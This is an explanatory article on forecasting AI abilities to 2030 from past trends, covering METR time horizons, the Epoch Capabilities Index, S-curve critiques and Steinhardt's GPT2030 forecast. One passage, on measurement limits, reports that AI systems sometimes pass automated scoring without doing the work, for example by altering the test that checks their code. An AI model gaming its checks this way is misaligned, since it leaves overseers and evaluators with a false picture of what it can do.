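# Forecasting AI abilities around 2030 by extrapolating past progress, up to superhuman research

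## What is being forecast, and how a trend becomes a forecast

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date. Much of the current debate is about how capable they will be at mathematics and AI research around 2030. Mathematics interests forecasters partly because a computer can check a formal proof, which makes progress hard to fake. AI research interests them because a system that did it well could help build its own successors. Forecasters want to know whether they can use past progress to predict what AI will do in these two fields by then. Some researchers measure the rate of improvement and expect it to hold. Others expect progress to speed up before 2030, or expect the abilities to take much longer.

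Events of 2026 have moved the starting point for these forecasts. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft by the chairs of a Dutch group on AI and mathematics, lists several long-standing problems solved with substantial help from AI. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 27 November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of it. The proof was then at most a few weeks old, so it is safer to treat it as a claim. VentureBeat added that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results.

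### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes two kinds of forecast in his lecture notes, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*. A zeroth-order forecast assumes that tomorrow will look roughly like yesterday, which is often a good assumption. A student whose last three assignments each took 12 to 16 hours should expect about the same from the next one, even if adding up estimates for each problem gives seven hours. In 2023, when he projected what language models would be like in 2030, Steinhardt used the term a little differently, to mean taking the best present system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. That guess isn't tied to the measured rate of progress, and in a fast-moving field it tends to be too low.

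To make a first-order forecast, the forecaster measures a quantity at several dates, works out how quickly it has changed, and assumes that rate will continue. Steinhardt's notes use the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. In late February 2020, many people assumed that the end of March would look much like the present. Extrapolating recent case counts would have predicted a rise, but its size depended on the kind of line used. On an ordinary scale, a straight line through the British data for 15 to 25 February gave only about 0.002 extra cases per million people each day. A straight line through the logarithm of the count, which assumes that cases multiply by a fixed factor each day, predicted many more cases by mid-March and fitted the following weeks much better. The choice of quantity mattered too, since a line through the number of free intensive-care beds would have shown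 little sign of the coming outbreak.

The pandemic also shows how the method fails. Early in 2020, cases were doubling perhaps every 4.5 days. At that rate, a few hundred cases would have grown to the world's entire population within four months. Something eventually slows fast growth. Steinhardt still thinks most people underestimate how long trends last, so he starts from the measured rate and then looks for reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up.

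### The quantities that forecasters extend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, that people use to score and compare AI systems. Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, so early systems fail nearly all of it, later ones pass nearly all of it, and the scores distinguish systems only in between. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90% as a rough cut-off. It also defines saturation statistically, as the point where the standard deviation (the spread) of scores among systems released at about the same time approaches zero. A single benchmark therefore stops providing information about progress once systems become good at it.

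Two other measures avoid the ceiling. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A capability index estimates a single score for each system from many benchmarks, so harder benchmarks can still distinguish between systems once easier ones saturate. The public index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 systems.

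For a quantity with no ceiling, forecasters often quote a doubling time, which is how long it takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. Modest differences in doubling time can change the forecast date a lot. If a system has a time horizon of one hour, reaching 40 hours, a working week, takes a little over five doublings. That is about three years if each doubling takes seven months, and less than two years if each takes four.

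An S-curve is growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Its early part is very hard to tell from a true exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits three growth curves to the time-horizon record of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and reports that the S-curve fits best by a wide margin. This is weak evidence about where the trend will bend, because the record contains few systems and the paper judges each curve on the same points used to fit it.

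### Why raw scores cannot follow a straight line

The best system on a hypothetical benchmark scores 10% in the first year, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. The average gain is 25 points a year. Extending that gain in a straight line gives 85% in the fourth year and an impossible 110% in the fifth.

The usual fix is to extrapolate the log-odds of success instead of the percentage score. The odds are the share of tasks that a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, so they can grow without limit while the percentage stays below 100. In the example, scores of 10%, 30% and 60% give odds of 0.11, 0.43 and 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a score p, which gives −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41. They rise by an average of 1.30 a year, which means that the odds multiply by about 3.7 each year. Two more years at that rate would bring the score to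 about 85% and then about 95%.

| Year | Best score | Log-odds | Straight line in raw score | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.20 | | |
| 2 | 30% | −0.85 | | |
| 3 | 60% | 0.41 | | |
| 4 | | 1.71 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | | 3.01 | 110% | 95% |
| 6 | | 4.31 | 135% | 99% |

The two methods give the same forecast for one year and then diverge. The log-odds line becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, when plotted as percentages. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) assumes this shape when it predicts benchmark scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares it with a more flexible curve on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and finds that the two curves are largely similar for leading systems.

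The assumed pace of progress can affect a forecast far more than the scale used to extend the trend. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, by Steinhardt, considers MATH, a benchmark of difficult high-school math problems. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, and extending the raw scores gave 85.1% for June 2023. Extending the same two points in log-odds gives about 88%, so changing the scale would not have made the forecast more cautious. The log-odds figure is higher because an S-curve is steepest in the middle. Steinhardt noticed that progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a first big jump, so he guessed that MATH would advance at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. After weighing other considerations, he settled on a middle estimate of 73%.

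### Four targets that people confuse

A trend yields a dated forecast only when someone specifies the level of ability to be reached. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint that audits the public evidence, Costa (2026) argues that such a forecast needs a target precise enough to check, an axis along which to track progress (computing power, for example) and a rule for the threshold. The observations must also be comparable, but a score depends on the benchmark version, the system's tools and computing budget, and the grading method. Costa had set out to build his own forecast from training computation and METR's time horizons, but only seven of the 62 systems he selected had public figures for both.

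The threshold is hard to set even when the data are good. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and extrapolates it to around 4.4 units by October 2028. A forecaster needs separate evidence of what work a system with that score can do to judge whether it could replace a mathematician or a research engineer.

Superhuman mathematics is the forecasting target closest to the news of November 2026. In the narrow sense, it means proving precisely stated theorems better than the best mathematicians do, and in the wide sense it also includes choosing the questions, inventing the concepts and explaining why the results matter. Brune and van Erven, who borrow the phrase "proof abundance" from the mathematician Terence Tao, argue that the main bottleneck is now imagination rather than finding proofs. If they are right, AI could become superhuman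 in the narrow sense well before it does in the wide one.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, uses the "automated coder" as a milestone. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the choice is between the AI and the engineers as a group, the AI need not beat every engineer at every task. The older "superhuman coder" milestone in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is stricter because the AI must be able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

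The AI Futures Project also uses the term "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Besides writing code, such a researcher has to decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power and what ambiguous results mean.

Forecasters who distinguish between these targets give them different dates. In the April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the automated coder, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of having arrived, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who commented under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put superhuman coding close to Kokotajlo's date and the full automation of AI research about two and a half years later, around early 2031. The reader later described these views as not very stable.

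Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, conflated two of the targets in November 2026. He argued that AI research is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and concluded that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", as The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* quotes him. Yet Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his view that the remaining hurdles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Those hurdles make up much of the difference between proving a theorem and running a research programme. A program can check a formal proof line by line, while an AI experiment takes time and hardware, and researchers may disagree about its result. Wang may be right that reasoning ability is no longer the main constraint. But to forecast a date for automated research, he would still need an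 estimate of how long the other hurdles will take to clear, which a proof in number theory does not provide.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the broadest of the four targets and has the least settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of concepts. One definition requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. Another requires systems that match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The related term "transformative AI" requires economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The wording of a forecasting question alone can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation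 of labor".

The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, although software can spread much faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

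### Other ways of forecasting

The RAND review, published in April 2026, compares several alternatives to extrapolation. It synthesizes existing work and contains no new measurements. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.

Expert surveys draw on people who know the technology. Their median forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, which suggests either that the evidence changed quickly or that the opinions were never firm. Sarma and colleagues note that these experts have no track record on AGI, and cite a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked.

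Prediction platforms pool the estimates of many forecasters and react faster. On Metaculus, the best known, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a platform needs a question that a judge can settle, so it has to define AGI more narrowly, which probably makes the forecast date earlier.

A third approach models the causes of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model forecast when enough computing power would be available to match estimates of what the human brain uses, with a median around 2050. Later analyses with newer data moved the central estimate to around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Builders of such models have to state their assumptions, but modest changes to poorly known inputs can shift the brain-based dates by decades.

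*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) considers a cruder method, which is to extend the revenue of leading AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. That revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, with world output at roughly $110 trillion, it would reach that point in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project admits that the method is a bit silly but gives it a little weight, because its best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone.

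The RAND review notes that trend extrapolation is based on observable data and has worked in neighbouring fields such as computer chips. But the method assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. More fundamentally, the review warns that the relationship between what researchers can measure and general intelligence is "unclear". Test questions leak into training data, a benchmark may not measure the skill it is named after, and developers may tune their systems to popular tests. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. That is close to the roughly 90% expected of human experts, but the 2024 systems still could not do most of those experts' jobs.

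## How progress is measured and projected to 2030

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index have both risen steadily enough that they are easy to extrapolate to 2030, but it is harder to work out what the projected values would mean.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so a single very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

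According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

An AI system then attempts each task, usually six times, with tools for writing and running code. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

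p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the chance that the system completes it. METR estimates the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each system. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a β of about 0.58. For example, the curve with this β predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

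An AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the test suite, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the system runs, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

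### What the 80% horizon adds

Half the time is a poor standard for most jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all. The 80% horizon answers part of this objection. It comes from the same fitted curve, at the point where p reaches 80%:

h₈₀ = h × e^(−1.39/β)

A system with a flat curve (a small β) has a wide gap between its two horizons, because it succeeds at some long tasks while failing some short ones. Claude Opus 4.5's longer horizon was nearly 11 times its shorter one.

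Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays forecast dates less than the factor of 11 suggests, because METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. A factor of 11 is about 3.4 doublings, so any milestone arrives roughly 14 months later if horizons double every four months, or two years later if they double every seven. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Marcus is right that nobody has shown the trend holds at 99% reliability, although METR expects that it does.

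### The series and its doubling times

The second step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = a + b × d

where d is the date on which a company released the model. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. The values below are mostly those given by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
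|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and the accompanying table (METR, 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates are longer, at about four months, which is also the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

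Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. On the original set, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 9 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released two years later, had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes. On the new set, their horizons were about 4 minutes and 3 hours 57 minutes, though neither model had changed. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time is about five and a half months on the original set and about four months on the new one.

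On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12, while its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to 70. The 89-day doubling time dates from before the correction, but the mistake had little effect on it. At that rate, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. Cutting the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days.

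### One projection, three answers

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and December 2030 is 58 months later. The table below extends the trend from that starting point at each of the three rates, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2030 | 50% horizon in December 2030 | Horizon passes one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.3 | 3,700 hours (about 2 working years) | mid-2030 |
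| 4 months | 14.5 | 280,000 hours (about 140 working years) | mid-2028 |
| 89 days | 19.8 | 11 million hours (about 5,600 working years) | late 2027 |

The highest answer is about 3,000 times the lowest, entirely because of which past years are fitted. Uncertainty about the starting point matters much less. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

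The dates in the last column are much closer together. At all three growth rates, the horizon reaches one working year between late 2027 and mid-2030. Under exponential growth, a large difference in the horizon's length amounts to a modest difference in time. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore estimate when the horizon will reach some useful length, instead of its length at a fixed date.

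A long window averages out short bursts of progress, but it gives weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which companies built quite differently from current systems. A short window reflects how companies work now, but it rests on few models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the January update implies growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If so, the recent rate reflects a one-off gain from a new method, and forecasters should not extend it to 2030.

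A horizon of 140 working years is hard to interpret. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody can easily split up, so it counts solving a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Human projects that take 140 years of labour do exist, but teams complete them by dividing them into parts. No single tester could supply a time for one, so METR could not check the figure. If the four-month rate held, one can say at most that task length would probably no longer be what stopped AI systems from completing the kind of task METR sets.

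METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and mathematics is not among their main subjects. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that AI companies record far shorter horizons on their own everyday tasks.

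### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on test scores, so it needs no human timings. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and it resembles the way exam boards compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

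score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope of score against ability depends on how similar the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

GPT-4 had an estimated ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 had one of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 14% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. The researchers estimated abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 actual scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by finding the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores together.

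This works because the benchmarks have models in common. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the newest models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, so neither benchmark alone can show how far apart GPT-2 and a new model are. Models released in between have taken both easy and hard tests, and their results link the two ends of the scale. The researchers excluded any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would add little to those links.

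On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The estimates rise in a straight line even though the method doesn't force them to, since its formula contains no dates. This is better evidence of a steady trend than a straight line through any one benchmark.

The ability scores also track METR's time horizons closely. A simple conversion from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Under this conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

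The paper converts its forecast of 4.4 units in October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks, because the paper's formula converts 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours, close to a full working year, while 17 weeks of 40 hours would be only 680 hours. Readers who take them as working weeks will underestimate the forecast by a factor of almost three.

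### Extending the index to 2030

The same method can be applied to the public index, which has larger numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score in September 2026, at 167, and recent estimates put the trend at 14 to 16 points a year. If the trend continues for the four years and four months to the end of 2030, the top score will rise by 60 to 69 points, to about 230.

A score of 230 doesn't correspond to any particular ability. Adding ten points to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale and flattening the slopes to match. The researchers therefore had to set the zero and the size of a unit by convention, using WinoGrande. A score on this scale has meaning only in relation to nearby models and benchmarks, and there are none near 230.

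One way to interpret the projection is to compare it with the gap between familiar models. At 0.55 units a year, the leading model at the end of 2030 would be almost three times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4. But according to the paper, people who used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 have only a vague sense of how much better GPT-5 was, so the comparison doesn't show which tasks the 2030 model could do.

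ECI points can also be converted into time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This agrees with METR's trend, which supports the estimate for the recent past but adds little for 2030, since the rule was derived from models METR had already measured. Extending it another 60 points assumes that a relationship seen among existing systems will hold for another 12 doublings.

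A single score also hides differences between subjects. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall score predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that concentrated on code could raise its models' scores without making them much better at anything else. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. Anthropic maintains an internal version of the index, the AECI. Its recent rise is mainly relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development.

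### The argument that the curve has already bent

The preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, challenges the assumption behind all these projections. It takes the 15 leading models in METR's original record, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fits an S-curve to their horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches, and the two δ terms set how fast the curve rises and when. The best fit puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had tried an S-curve in its original study and found an inflection point far in the future.

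This result depends heavily on how the preprint measures error. It minimizes the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits a line to its logarithm. With the raw horizon, a 20-minute miss counts the same for GPT-5, which could do tasks of more than two hours, as for GPT-4, which could do tasks of a few minutes. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the shape of the curve. The S-curve has an average squared error of 27 on this measure and METR's exponential has 340, but METR did not try to minimize that quantity. The preprint acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable.

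The preprint's second model treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the "reasoning" training that companies introduced in late 2024, and fits a separate S-curve to each. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The preprint also proves that the product of several S-curves with staggered starts can look exponential until the last of them levels off. On this account, METR's trend has stayed straight because new breakthroughs happened to arrive before earlier ones levelled off, and extending it to 2030 assumes that more will follow.

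METR argues against S-curves in general because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in the data can lead to very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available. The second reason is a fair criticism of any ceiling fitted to 15 points, but it also means that METR's data can't rule out a slowdown just after the last model. The preprint accepts that continued exponential growth is plausible and says that its aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are.

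In a rough test against later models, the simpler S-curve failed within months. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which for this curve is June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tests that the preprint used, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is missing from the preprint's list, was slightly over that on the same tests in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16, both on a newer set of tasks that gives recent models somewhat higher horizons. But the change of tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by only about a third, and even the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval, at 5 hours, is above the ceiling.

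The two-part model is harder to test. It puts the reasoning bend in June 2026, so any slowdown would appear in models released after that. By then, the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 were too easy to measure the leading systems accurately.

### Where the measurements give out

METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. It needs both tasks that a system usually passes and tasks that it usually fails to find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and it had too few that systems usually fail. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

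Because there are so few long tasks, the way cheating is scored can change a result considerably. A system sometimes passes the automated scoring without doing the work, for example by altering the test that checks its code. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a system passes 8 of 16 tasks that each take 16 hours, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. If reviewers count three of those passes as failures because the system cheated, its success rate falls to 31%. If its success rate declines with task length as steeply as that of Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would then be about four hours. At a four-month doubling time, that reduction is equivalent to eight months of progress.

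The human times have problems too. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers, on contrived tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much errors in the human times would matter. Testers who were systematically fast or slow could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so Witkin's criticism casts more doubt on the horizons than on the rate of progress.

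One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. Those long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional. As a result, recent models' time horizons would be underestimated, and the true trend would be faster than measured.

METR has started to use measures that don't depend on the length of a task. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 to make the training 1% faster. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus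 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. A model was cheaper than human researchers only for budgets below its horizon. The $2,500 estimate is very uncertain and applies to a single contest, in which people had already heavily optimized the training.

METR published the largest revision on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff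 considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful evaluation is much closer to a researcher's job than fixing a bug is, so these results are directly relevant to forecasts of automated research. They cannot be extrapolated yet, because every model has failed the test and there is no rate of improvement to extend.

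## The view that current trends continue to 2030

The simplest forecast is that AI will keep improving at about its recent rate until 2030. Few people who hold this view think the trends will last forever. Its proponents argue that measured rates have predicted progress better than intuition has, and that anyone who expects a break before 2030 should say what will cause it.

The growth of computing power is one of the better examples for this view. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Someone who extended the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest run of 2024 fairly accurately.

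Forecasts of abilities have often been too low, even when the forecaster started from a trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the pace had picked up. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally, but she called her forecast much too conservative. Her experience supports extrapolation over guesswork, but suggests that the long-run rate was too slow.

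Epoch AI disputes the common objection that training ever larger models has "hit a wall". It sees little public evidence that larger models have stopped getting better at predicting text. It also cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with more computation than GPT-4, as evidence that larger models are still improving at useful tasks. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than the earlier GPT-4o on GPQA, the science benchmark, and 26% higher on the hardest questions in MATH. A tenfold increase in computation had recently come with gains of 14% and 19% on those tests, so GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend.

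OpenAI nevertheless withdrew GPT-4.5. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that further scaling may not bring proportionate economic value. That matters because the trend depends on continued investment. Epoch AI accepts that scaling is getting harder, but expects there to be enough money, data, chips and power until 2030.

The trends have also continued since developers introduced reasoning training in late 2024. Epoch AI considers this advance compatible with steady progress, because many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of computation while answering. But it concedes that nobody can reliably predict such advances.

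### Steinhardt's forecast of GPT2030

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Steinhardt published a first-order forecast of language models in 2030. He used the name GPT2030 for a hypothetical system with the abilities, computing resources and speed that the trends implied. To estimate its size and training budget, he combined projections of computing power and data with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's size, data and computation to its performance. He judged its abilities mainly from how fast models were improving on particular benchmarks. He estimated its speed by timing existing models and considering how much faster they could run if companies spread the work over more chips.

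| Property of GPT2030 | Steinhardt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Superhuman ability at some tasks | Coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly protein engineering |
| Fast work | 5 times human speed (0.5 to 20) |
| Many parallel copies | Enough computation for 1.8 million years of work at human speed (0.4 to 10 million) |
| Shared learning | About 2,500 human years of learning a day |
| More kinds of training data | Images and video, and perhaps molecular structures, network traffic and astronomical data |

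He gave each range in brackets a 50% chance of containing the true value, and a 25% chance each to a lower or higher value. He thought the ranges were probably too narrow.

Steinhardt based his coding forecast on recent results. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on interview-style programming problems that appeared after its training ended. On APPS, a harder set, the best score had risen from 7.8% to 25.5%, and forecasters on Metaculus expected it to reach 80% in 2027. Steinhardt considered a score of 80% better than all but the very best programmers would get. He expected hacking to improve along with coding, and noted that a model can search far more code for weaknesses than a person can.

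Steinhardt expected superhuman mathematics for several reasons. The best score on MATH had recently risen sharply, and researchers still had obvious improvements to make, such as reducing arithmetic errors, improving step-by-step reasoning, collecting better data and translating informal arguments into a language that a computer can check. He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, particularly in mathematics, since evolution did not specialise people for it as it did for vision. He argued that by the time a model recognises events in a video as well as a person does, it will probably be much better than people at mathematics. Finally, mathematicians work by thinking and writing, without slow experiments, and they can tell when they have proved a theorem.

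Steinhardt also stated the forecast in a testable form. Suppose GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego each receive five theorem statements picked at random from a combinatorics journal. He gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of them than the median faculty member, and would be faster than the median on those it proved. This would be superhuman mathematics only in a narrow sense, and the comparison is with a typical professional rather than the best in the world.

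The weakest step in this argument is the move from MATH to research. The rate of improvement on high-school problems is not enough to predict how long AI will take to prove theorems publishable in journals. Steinhardt had to estimate that using his own judgement, although the proofs reported in 2026 suggest that he did not overestimate the pace.

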